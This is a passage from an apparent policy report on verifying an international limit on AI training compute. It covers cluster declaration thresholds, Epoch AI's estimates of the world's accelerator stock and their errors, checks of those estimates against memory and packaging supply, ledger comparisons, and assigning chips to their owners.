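Including every gaming card would make the inventory unmanageable. If 20 million cards were each worth a tenth of an H100, they would add 2 million H100-equivalents spread across millions of homes. Scher and colleagues avoid this by making the duty to declare chips depend on the size of a cluster. They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they would cover any hardware that someone could configure for AI, if enough of it is in one place or on one fast network. A student with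 two gaming cards would have no duties, but someone with 200 in a warehouse would have to declare them. The total would leave out most gaming GPUs, and inspectors would watch for bulk purchases instead.

### The smallest holding to declare

Scher and colleagues would require a declaration for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Two sets of chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, the connection between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or they work together on a task. Seven TPU v7s would exceed the cut-off, as would 51 A100s or about 107 H20s.

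The authors set the cut-off at 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals own them and nobody would cross the line by accident. Sixteen H100s also need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the authors' draft requires approval for a training run. The authors would have preferred a lower cut-off but expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be very hard to find. They accept that the cut-off might have to fall to 8.

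Two other proposals would require a license for clusters above a certain speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) sets the threshold at 10^17 FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) sets it at 10^18. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, these thresholds correspond to about 101 and 1,010 chips. If they referred to 8-bit operations, half as many chips would reach them.

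The table shows how many data centers might have to declare at each of these levels. The counts are 2023 estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for data centers of all kinds. They are based on electricity demand, with one megawatt taken as equivalent to 1,000 H100s.

| Cut-off | H100s | FLOP in one year | Data centers at or above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of 10 megawatts | 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 335–1,325 |
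| Aguirre | 1,010 | 1.3 × 10^25 | about 1,300–30,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 101 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | 2 × 10^23 | more than 10,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 10,000 chips to 100 multiplies the number of candidate sites by 8 to 90. Many of these data centers contain no accelerators, so fewer sites would actually have to declare. But the estimates probably miss many company server rooms and Chinese facilities, and they don't cover clusters as small as 16 H100s, which draw only about 16 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary office building. If 1% of the world stock were in clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, averaging 40, those clusters alone would add 5,000 declarations.

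Whether a cut-off is safe depends on the training limit it supports. Under *A Narrow Path*, a violator who wanted to reach the limit of 10^27 FLOP in a year would have to combine about 800 clusters that were each just too small to need a license. Under Aguirre's proposal, which has the same limit, about 80 would be enough. Scher and colleagues set by far the lowest cut-off, but their training limit is also 1,000 times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. Five undeclared clusters could together reach it in a year, or two on their own more generous assumptions about speed. Their cut-off makes a violation inconvenient, but the real safeguard is a separate rule that forbids people to combine small clusters or split large ones to avoid a declaration.

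That rule is hard to enforce from a register of clusters, since a company with 15 H100s in each of 50 buildings would not appear there. Adding up each owner's chips across all sites would catch it. An agreement could therefore have two cut-offs, perhaps 16 H100-equivalents for a cluster and 100 for an owner. The second would add little work, because a company that owns 100 such chips has spent millions of dollars on them and should have the invoices.

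The parties could also start with the largest clusters and lower the threshold in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which operators declare and consolidate clusters above 100,000 chips within ten days, those above 10,000 within the next thirty days, and smaller ones later. They note that a staged approach gives governments more time to hide chips.

Nuclear arms control developed similarly, though over decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspections began with research reactors and expanded to every nuclear facility in a country. Non-nuclear states had to declare their nuclear material, but inspectors could exempt small quantities. States that later signed the stricter Additional Protocol also had to report the exempted amounts. An AI agreement could likewise exempt small clusters from inspection but require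 a one-line report of their existence, so that their chips are still included in the total.

### Chips that are not running

Chips may spend months in warehouses before anyone uses them, and public estimates treat this period inconsistently. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online, but its sources don't always distinguish delivered chips from online ones. In February 2026, Amazon reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the chips were in operation or only delivered, and the statement came five weeks after the end of the year it was supposed to describe. Epoch AI suggests that these ambiguities could add an error of about 10%. For this one statement, that is 140,000 chips, or 93,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the one-year tolerance for 10^27 FLOP.

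Epoch AI gives no estimate of how long delivered chips wait for installation or electricity. Even a moderate delay would leave a large share of the stock idle. More than 10 million H100-equivalents reached buyers in 2025, and if deliveries followed the growth trend, about a third of them arrived in the last quarter. If chips took three months on average to go into service, over 3 million H100-equivalents would have been idle at the end of the year.

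A baseline should include all of these. A boxed accelerator can be used for training as soon as someone plugs it in, and it is easier to steal or divert than one in a running data center, where customers would notice its absence. Satellite images and electricity bills don't reveal boxed accelerators, so inspectors would have to visit warehouses as well as data centers and check serial numbers on sealed boxes.

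Chips in transit can appear on two lists or on none. A simple remedy is to keep each chip on the sender's list until the recipient confirms its arrival. Once an agreement is in force, Scher and colleagues would go further by requiring governments to announce every transfer at least 14 days in advance and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move.

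Repairs need a similar rule. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty accelerator under warranty, the production total includes both chips, but the customer will declare only the one in the server. The returned chip will be unaccounted for unless the manufacturer lists it.

#### Lifetimes and failures

Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia accelerator at three to six years and notes that the exact figure is controversial. It does not subtract retired chips from its count, because sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. If every chip had stopped working after three years, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 3% smaller. With a six-year life, almost all the chips sold since 2022 would still have been available.

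That reasoning depends on continued growth. If a halt also stopped production, no new chips would offset the losses. If chips last three to six years, those from 2025 would wear out between 2028 and 2031, and within a few years most of the inventory would be worn out or close to it. But owners often retire accelerators because newer ones are cheaper to run, and they would no longer have that reason if nobody could buy newer ones. Lifetimes from the boom years are therefore a poor guide to how long a violator could keep old chips working.

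The rate at which chips fail before retirement is also unknown, because the sales data don't include it. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point of annual failures would remove 200,000.

#### Proof of destruction

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It would let owners destroy chips only under supervision and with approved methods, and it leaves the technical details to an annex.

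Inspectors might start by comparing the chip's serial number with the register and running a short test to confirm that it is a real accelerator and not an empty casing. They would then watch a machine shred the whole package, including the memory. The draft prohibits salvaging parts without permission, which makes sense because high-bandwidth memory is scarce and a hidden factory could use it in new accelerators. Inspectors have verified the destruction of larger objects, including most of the 97 production facilities that governments declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

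No inspector was present when owners scrapped chips before the agreement, so the evidence would be recyclers' invoices, manufacturers' records of warranty returns, and company accounts that show when an asset was written off. These records are weaker evidence than a supervised shredding, because an owner could sell a working chip and record it as waste. The parties could accept them for a single lost server but require matching records from an independent recycler or manufacturer for larger numbers. Most of the scrapped chips would be A100s and older models. If owners could account for only half of the 560,000 H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2022, inspectors would begin with an unexplained gap of 280,000.

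## Estimating how many accelerators exist from public records

By the end of 2025, designers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, more than half of them in that year alone, according to Epoch AI. No company or government publishes such a total, so Epoch AI estimates it from company accounts, executives' remarks, press reports on prices and, for some chips, satellite images of data centers. The estimates clearly show how fast the industry is growing, but they are much less precise than a halt would require. Companies have given figures for three types of chip, and Epoch AI's estimates differed from them by 8%, 15% and 79%.

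### The world stock

The first edition of the database, published on January 8, 2026, put the world's capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Most of the increase to 20 million probably reflects later sales rather than better evidence about earlier ones. When that edition came out, Nvidia's published accounts ran only to October 2025, and the last quarter of the year probably added more than 3 million H100-equivalents.

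The table divides the 20 million among the designers by adding up Epoch AI's figures for individual chips. AMD's total is extrapolated from its revenue, and Google's is roughly what remains after subtracting everyone else's.

| Designer | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13–14 million | about two thirds |
| Google | 3–4 million | 15–20% |
| AMD | about 1 million | 5% |
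| Amazon | about 1 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 3.5% |
| Cambricon | 35,000 | 0.2% |

Epoch AI last updated its sales data on November 24, 2026, and reports that new capacity doubles about every nine months. If the stock has grown at the same rate since the end of 2025, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. This is only a projection, but it fits the TPU figures, since Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter alone equaled a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025. The 80,000 chips that could safely go missing under a limit of 10^27 FLOP would be 0.2% of a stock of 40 million.

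### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold. The estimate therefore works backward from money to chips:

chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share / average price

Compute revenue is what Nvidia earns from AI chips and servers, excluding most networking equipment. It comes from Nvidia's accounts and is the most reliable of the three inputs. Analysts infer each chip generation's share of sales from what executives tell investors, for example that the newest generation made up nearly 70% of sales in a given quarter. Prices come from the press and market research firms, because large customers negotiate their own.

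The table applies this method to the H100 and its successor, the H200, for Nvidia's fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, using Epoch AI's revenue and price figures. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same speed, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute revenue | $102.3 billion |
| Minus software and cloud services (about 3%) | $3.1 billion |
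| Minus the new Blackwell generation | $11 billion |
| Minus the H20 (about 13%) | $13.3 billion |
| Revenue from the H100 and H200 | $74.9 billion |
| Divided by an average price of $28,200 | 2.66 million chips |

The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January 2026 data add up to 2.67 million for calendar year 2024, which begins a month earlier. The close match shows that a reader can reproduce the calculation, but the inputs could still be wrong.

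Price is the weakest of them. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. The same revenue would buy 3 million chips at the lower price and 2.34 million at the higher. That difference, from one year's sales of one generation, is about eight times the number of chips that could safely go missing under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Published prices vary even more. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, after a price cut, the Financial Times cited a figure of $20,000 to $23,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

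Some of the revenue also pays for things other than chips. Nvidia sells part of its output as complete servers, and by one estimate a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. Other companies assemble most of the servers, so the effect on Nvidia's average price is smaller, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. Epoch AI allows for this by widening its price range.

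Analysts who misjudge each chip generation's share of revenue will get the wrong total, even if the revenue and prices are correct, because newer chips provide more computing power for the same money. In 2025, an H100 cost about $25,600, while a GB200, which was 2.5 times as fast, cost about $37,000. A billion dollars of revenue therefore represents 39,000 H100-equivalents if it came from H100s, and 68,000 if it came from GB200s.

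### Chips with less evidence

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and ordinary server processors as one figure. It has said that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the third quarter of 2025 analysts have to estimate their revenue, at roughly $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion. The prices they use range from $10,000 for an older chip to $30,000 for a new one.

#### Google

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom, a listed company. Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, of which roughly 65%, or $13 billion, came from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of this to Google. It estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the manufacturing cost, which includes silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. A TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, so if Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit,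 Google pays about $12,500. Epoch AI's range is $9,800 to $14,700, but one research firm put the price at $8,000.

The estimate depends heavily on which TPUs Google bought. If Google had spent all $12 billion on the v6e, a cheap recent model, it would have received 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The same money spent on the older v5p would have bought about 930,000. Broadcom publishes no breakdown, so Epoch AI relies on launch dates and conversations with industry experts. In January 2026, after experts commented on its assumptions, Epoch AI revised the mix of models. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

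The method is becoming harder to apply as Broadcom takes on more customers. Broadcom's AI revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. It also began shipping OpenAI's first chip that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If custom chips made up 60% of the revenue, they brought in about $10 billion. An error of five percentage points in the estimate of Google's share of that $10 billion would amount to $500 million, enough for about 42,000 TPU v7s, or 96,000 H100-equivalents.

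#### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among other analysts' estimates. These estimates largely agree on 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. For 2025, the totals range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascends of all types to SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

Analysts who nearly agree on the number of Huawei chips can still disagree about their total computing power. SemiAnalysis expected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is 13% lower, but its computing power is 30% lower, at about 390,000 H100-equivalents against 560,000 for SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI favors the SemiAnalysis estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed. The resulting 90% interval for 2025, from 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents,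 excludes Bernstein's figure. The January 2026 data includes a note that the ranges for Huawei's chips shouldn't be taken too literally.

Cambricon sells far fewer chips but publishes better figures. It reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in its annual report for 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centers, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators. Using reported unit sales avoids most of the guesswork about prices and revenue shares. The report also shows that Cambricon produced about 10,000 more chips than it sold, which a count of sales alone would miss.

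### Estimates against company figures

Nvidia and Amazon have disclosed totals for three types of chip, which outsiders can compare with the estimates. Nvidia's totals exclude sales to China, and it disclosed them in late 2025, before the database appeared. Only Amazon's total therefore tested an estimate that Epoch AI had already published.

| Chips | Estimate | Company figure | Error | Error in H100e |
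|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% | +300,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% | −1.15 million |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% | +740,000 |

By luck, the three errors nearly cancel out, leaving the combined total only about 110,000 H100-equivalents too low. If the Blackwell estimate had been too high by as much as it was too low, the total would have been off by about 2.2 million.

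The agreement between Epoch AI's H100 and H200 estimate and Nvidia's figure is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because it partly results from an adjustment. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its prices too high and its chip count too low. Correcting the error moved the estimate further above Nvidia's figure, so the analysts raised their price assumptions until the count was almost back where it had been.

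Nvidia's figure is itself imprecise. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million of these chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but he probably rounded both numbers. Epoch AI estimates the revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. An estimate of 4.3 million could be closer to the truth than Huang's 4 million.

The Blackwell error is harder to explain by rounding. Nvidia could have sold 3 million chips for the same revenue only if the average price was about 15% below Epoch AI's assumption. Buyers may have taken more of the cheaper, slower Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumed, in which case the missing computing power would be smaller than the table shows.

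#### The Trainium2 mistake

The largest error came from estimating a total from known sites. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the first version of Epoch AI's method, started with two large data centers that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The estimate assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

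In February 2026, Amazon said it had 1.4 million, well outside that range. Epoch AI has since lowered its figure for the two sites to about 1 million, so its earlier count was roughly 25% too high. The larger error was in the guess about how many chips were elsewhere, because the two sites held closer to three quarters of the total than half. Inspectors would face the same difficulty if they counted the chips at a few large sites and tried to infer how many were elsewhere.

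A better estimate was already available. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s for that year, based on the packaging capacity TSMC had set aside for Amazon. You et al. mentioned the forecast but considered it too low. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 1.1 million in 2025 and 300,000 in 2024.

### Ranges and omissions

According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals in the database extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. If the best estimate for a chip is 300,000, the true number probably lies between 200,000 and 450,000. Nvidia's ranges are narrower. The January 2026 estimate for the H100 and H200 in the third quarter of 2024 is 791,000 chips, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000, about 17% either way. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Trainium.

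These intervals apply to individual chips and quarters. Applying a factor of 1.5 to the whole stock would give a range of 13 to 30 million H100-equivalents, which is almost certainly too wide, because some errors cancel. If the total consisted of ten equally large parts with unrelated errors, the estimate would have a 90% chance of being within about 13% of the truth. But many errors have a common cause. If the analysts misjudge how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from server parts, their estimates for every quarter will be wrong in the same direction. Even 13% of 20 million is 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than 30 times the 80,000 that could safely go missing.

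Bookkeeping mistakes can also be large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its separate estimates of who owns the chips, which had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and so added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total. Epoch AI publishes its data and a record of its corrections, so outsiders can see when it corrects a mistake and how much the figures change.

#### Chips that were made but not sold

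For a halt, the most important omission may be finished chips that Nvidia has not yet sold. Reuters reported that the company had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell to China once it had permission. Epoch AI infers from an export rule and press reports that Nvidia had made about 2 million H200s by then. If so, roughly a third were still unsold.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it held many other finished chips. In late January 2026, its finished goods had cost $8.8 billion to produce, and Epoch AI attributes about $2.45 billion of this to the H200s. If three quarters of the rest were Blackwell GPUs that cost $7,000 each to make, Nvidia also held 680,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Together with the H200s, that would be 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the year-end stock. Nvidia normally ships most of its finished chips within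 about a quarter, so they soon enter the sales data, but a baseline inventory that used this data to count chips on a single day would miss those not yet sold.

Unsold chips can also drop out of the sales data. In April 2025, new US export restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling H20s to China, and the company wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. A write-down can reduce a chip's book value to zero, but the chip still works. Epoch AI calculates that the written-down inventory consisted of 600,000 to 700,000 chips, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

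#### Designers and years outside the data

Epoch AI has little evidence that the designers it leaves out make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. Intel, for example, told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each rated about as fast as an H100. The company never confirmed those sales and later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so the true number was probably much lower. Epoch AI also left Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, out of its 2025 total because it had too little information, though Morgan Stanley had forecast about 180,000 of them for that year.

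Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other designers. Leaving out earlier years makes little difference to the world total, but there could be enough older chips to matter under a low training limit. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, so its total is somewhat too high.

### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Few companies supply the advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging that accelerators need, so analysts can test whether enough of each existed to build the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this test among the purposes of a second database, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

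The analysts multiply the number of chips by the parts in each and allow for production failures. Nvidia's B300, for example, contains 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. At $15 per gigabyte, a million B300s would use $4.3 billion of this memory, or 12% of the roughly $35 billion of it that memory makers sold in 2025. Because factories use the parts two to three months before a chip reaches its buyer, the analysts also shift each quarter's chip count to an earlier date.

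Epoch AI's results for 2025 suggest that the four designers used these shares of the supply:

| Component | Share used by the four designers | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 10% |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | 87% | 13% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 90% |

The leftover supply of memory and packaging limits how many unrecorded chips anyone could have made. Suppose the four designers sold 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If all the leftover memory went into similar unrecorded chips, it would be enough for a ninth of the known production, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The leftover packaging would be enough for 1.5 million. Every such chip needs both, so the limit is 1.1 million. The real number is probably much smaller, because other designers also bought memory and some of the leftover capacity went unused.

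Wafer output is of little help in counting AI chips, because phone and computer makers use so many wafers that AI chips account for only about a tenth of the supply. A 5% error in estimating the world's wafer output would equal about half of the wafers the four AI designers used. Epoch AI's figures for one type of wafer are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

#### How far the check can be trusted

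Epoch AI acknowledges that its component estimates start from the same sales database they are meant to test, so any error in the number of chips carries over. The supply estimates are more independent because they rely on TSMC's accounts, figures from memory makers and analysts' reports on packaging capacity. If the sales estimates for 2025 were much too low, the true number of chips would have needed more memory than the industry produced.

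The memory check is less likely to reveal that an estimate is too high, because if there were fewer chips than estimated, there would just be more memory unaccounted for. Memory makers had sold out for the year by late 2025, so large unused stocks are unlikely, but customers may have stored some of what they bought. Still, an upper limit on production is more useful for a halt than a lower limit.

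The supply figures also have errors. Micron put the 2025 market for high-bandwidth memory at $35 billion and Goldman Sachs at $36 billion. The difference is less than 3%, but a billion dollars buys enough memory for about 230,000 B300s, or 580,000 H100-equivalents. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and analysts' estimates for the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

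Other analysts' estimates often come close to Epoch AI's. For Nvidia in 2024, JP Morgan estimated 192,000 packaging wafers and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, with JP Morgan at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan included other Broadcom customers. The general agreement is encouraging, but JP Morgan hasn't published its method, and analysts who follow the same industry tend to use the same information.

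Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones. Epoch AI gives a probability of about 5% that the four designers' estimated use of memory in 2025 exceeded the entire supply, and nearly zero for packaging. But in the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used an estimated 99% of all packaging capacity, so a small mistake about timing would push their estimated use above what was available.

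This test would not have detected the Trainium2 mistake. The 1.1 million nonexistent chips would have needed about $1.3 billion of memory if each had as much as an H100, which is less than the roughly $3.5 billion left over in 2025 alone. Morgan Stanley's more accurate forecast drew on packaging set aside for one named customer, which is much more informative than an industry total.

Component data can also show preparations for chips that no one has built yet. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's high-bandwidth memory did not go to the four designers. This coincides with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export restrictions took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million units to China in December. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four units, so the December shipments could have supplied about 1.75 million chips, almost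 four times as many Ascends as Huawei is thought to have made in all of 2024.

For 2025 production by the four US designers, the component check plausibly reduces the possible undercount from a factor of 1.5 to about 10%. About a million H100-equivalents could still go uncounted, enough for a dozen one-year training runs at a limit of 10^27 FLOP. The check also doesn't help establish how many chips Huawei has made, because the database doesn't cover Chinese designers.

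### Records that would replace the estimates

The companies involved could answer most of these questions from their own records. Nvidia has to know how many chips it ships to invoice its customers, and TSMC has to know how many packages it finishes. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon designed about 96% of the estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, so a few companies' records would cover nearly all of them.

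| Company | Useful record | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Units shipped and in stock, by model and date | Revenue shares and average prices |
| Broadcom | TPUs delivered, by model and customer | Google's share of revenue, profit margins and the mix of models |
| Amazon | Trainium chips received, by model and date | Public statements and inferences from sites |
| TSMC | Packages finished and rejected, by customer | Reported capacity and assumed failure rates |
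| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory units shipped, by customer | Market shares and prices per gigabyte |

For the world total, the companies would have to give the number of each model shipped up to the cut-off date and the number still in their warehouses. They wouldn't have to reveal prices or customer names, though the names matter for tracing the chips.

Inspectors could then compare ledgers from companies at different points in the chain. Suppose TSMC records a million finished packages for one designer, of which 40,000 failed testing. The designer should be able to account for 960,000. If it shipped 880,000 and has 70,000 in stock, 10,000 are missing. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the missing packages would equal 25,000 H100s, far too few to show up in any estimate based on revenue. A designer that wanted to hide chips would need matching false entries from TSMC and the memory makers.

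Rejected packages need their own records. Epoch AI assumes that between 95% and 99% of packages of the older, simpler type survive the process. If TSMC made 3 million, that range alone would leave the number of working chips uncertain by 120,000. TSMC's ledger would give the exact number of failures, but inspectors would still want proof that someone had destroyed the rejected packages.

Chinese production would remain the largest gap. The same government could control the chip designer, the factory and the ledgers of both, so comparing the two sets of ledgers would prove less. Foreign suppliers' records offer a partial check on the chips made so far, because Huawei long depended on silicon from TSMC and on imported memory. Inspectors could use Samsung's ledger to find out how much memory it sent to China in December 2024, and therefore how many Ascends Huawei could have built with it. As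 Chinese factories learn to make memory, foreign ledgers will be less useful for counting new chips, and inspectors will need access to the Chinese plants.

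## Assigning the stock to owners, countries and sites

To find a violator, inspectors need to know not only the world total but also which companies own the chips, which countries the chips are in and which buildings hold them. Public evidence is weaker for countries than for owners, and weakest for buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that seven American companies owned about 78% of the stock's computing power at the end of 2025. Customs records give only a rough breakdown by country. By November 2026, analysts had found the buildings that hold an estimated 45% of the stock, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center survey.

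### Owners

Analysts estimate who owns the chips by dividing the sales figures among the buyers. This is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums, because until the end of 2025 each company kept the chips it had designed. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells to many customers, so most of the work concerns its chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts with what Nvidia tells investors about the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, but the group it counts has varied. In most quarters it gave the figure for large cloud providers, which excludes Meta because Meta doesn't rent out computing power. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it gave slightly over 50% for all five hyperscalers.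 Epoch AI infers that the five accounted for more than 55% over the previous year.

Nvidia doesn't say how much each of the five bought. For Meta, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 9% to 10% of Nvidia's total revenue to Meta in 2024.
2. Data-center products brought in about 88% of that revenue, and Meta presumably bought nothing else from Nvidia. Its share of data-center revenue was therefore about 11%.
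3. Meta's capital spending reached $72 billion in 2025. If its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's products would have taken a smaller part of Meta's budget than the year before, which is unlikely in the middle of an AI boom. The analysts raised the share to about 13%.
4. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips for the same money.

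The last step uses a short formula:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' market share and d is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 10%, the result is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Companies that supply half of Nvidia's revenue would then receive about 53% of its chips.

Meta's own statements offer a partial check. In January 2024, it announced plans to buy 340,000 H100-generation GPUs that year, which would have been about 12.5% of all those sold, but it never confirmed that it had bought them. The evidence for Google and Amazon is weaker. Bloomberg put Google's purchases ahead of Amazon's in August 2024 and behind them in an estimate that ran to January 2025. Small adjustments to estimated shares involve many chips. Oracle's estimated share of 7% to 8% came to just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first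 nine months of 2025, or about 70,000 per percentage point.

CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), is much easier to estimate because it is publicly traded and must publish detailed accounts. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts the added megawatts into chips at 1,472 watts for an H100 and 2,080 for the newer B200, including each chip's share of the server and network. This gives 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed bring the total to 852,000, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

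For xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, the analysts instead estimated the capacity of its two large data centers in Memphis and assumed that the company owned little else.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
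| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| All others | 3.4 million | 17% |

Google's figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the next row is the rest of the five hyperscalers' combined 71%. The first four rows add up to 15.7 million, the same number Koopmanschap and Barten use for chips that can be linked to a company, so their figure is also in H100-equivalents, not physical chips.

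Most of these estimates link chips to owners only loosely. The analysts estimated what share of Nvidia's sales Microsoft probably received, for example, but nobody has matched a particular chip to the company. Assigning one hyperscaler's chips to another would do little harm, but overstating the five hyperscalers' combined purchases would do more. If their share of Nvidia's chips were five percentage points lower, another 650,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents would belong to unnamed owners.

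The table is also a year old, and the market has changed since. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of supplying it with one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who still assigned every TPU to Google would list all of these chips under the wrong owner.

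#### The unnamed owners

The 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the last row are about 42 times the number that could safely go missing under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of them. Many others belong to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote but companies usually own. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, and national laboratories bought many of AMD's chips for scientific computing.

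A list of well-known neoclouds would probably leave most of the remaining chips unassigned. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is also true of chip holdings, those 15 companies hold less than 850,000 H100-equivalents, and at least 2.5 million belong to other owners. Some of the remaining chips are no longer where sales records would place them. The analysts assume that smugglers did not obtain chips from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents they think smugglers took to China must have come from the remaining chips.

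Even when the company that holds the chips is known, it may be unclear who controls them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. At $40,000 per chip, that would buy about 115,000 chips. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners of Megaspeed, some of whom may have ties to China.

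Sales records also count chips before their final owners receive them. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers for someone else. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of its revenue in the last fiscal year, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data-center purchases were for American and European buyers. On a baseline's cut-off date, some of the chips attributed to Microsoft or Meta would still be in a server maker's factory, and inspectors who looked for them only at Microsoft and Meta would report a shortage.

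### Countries

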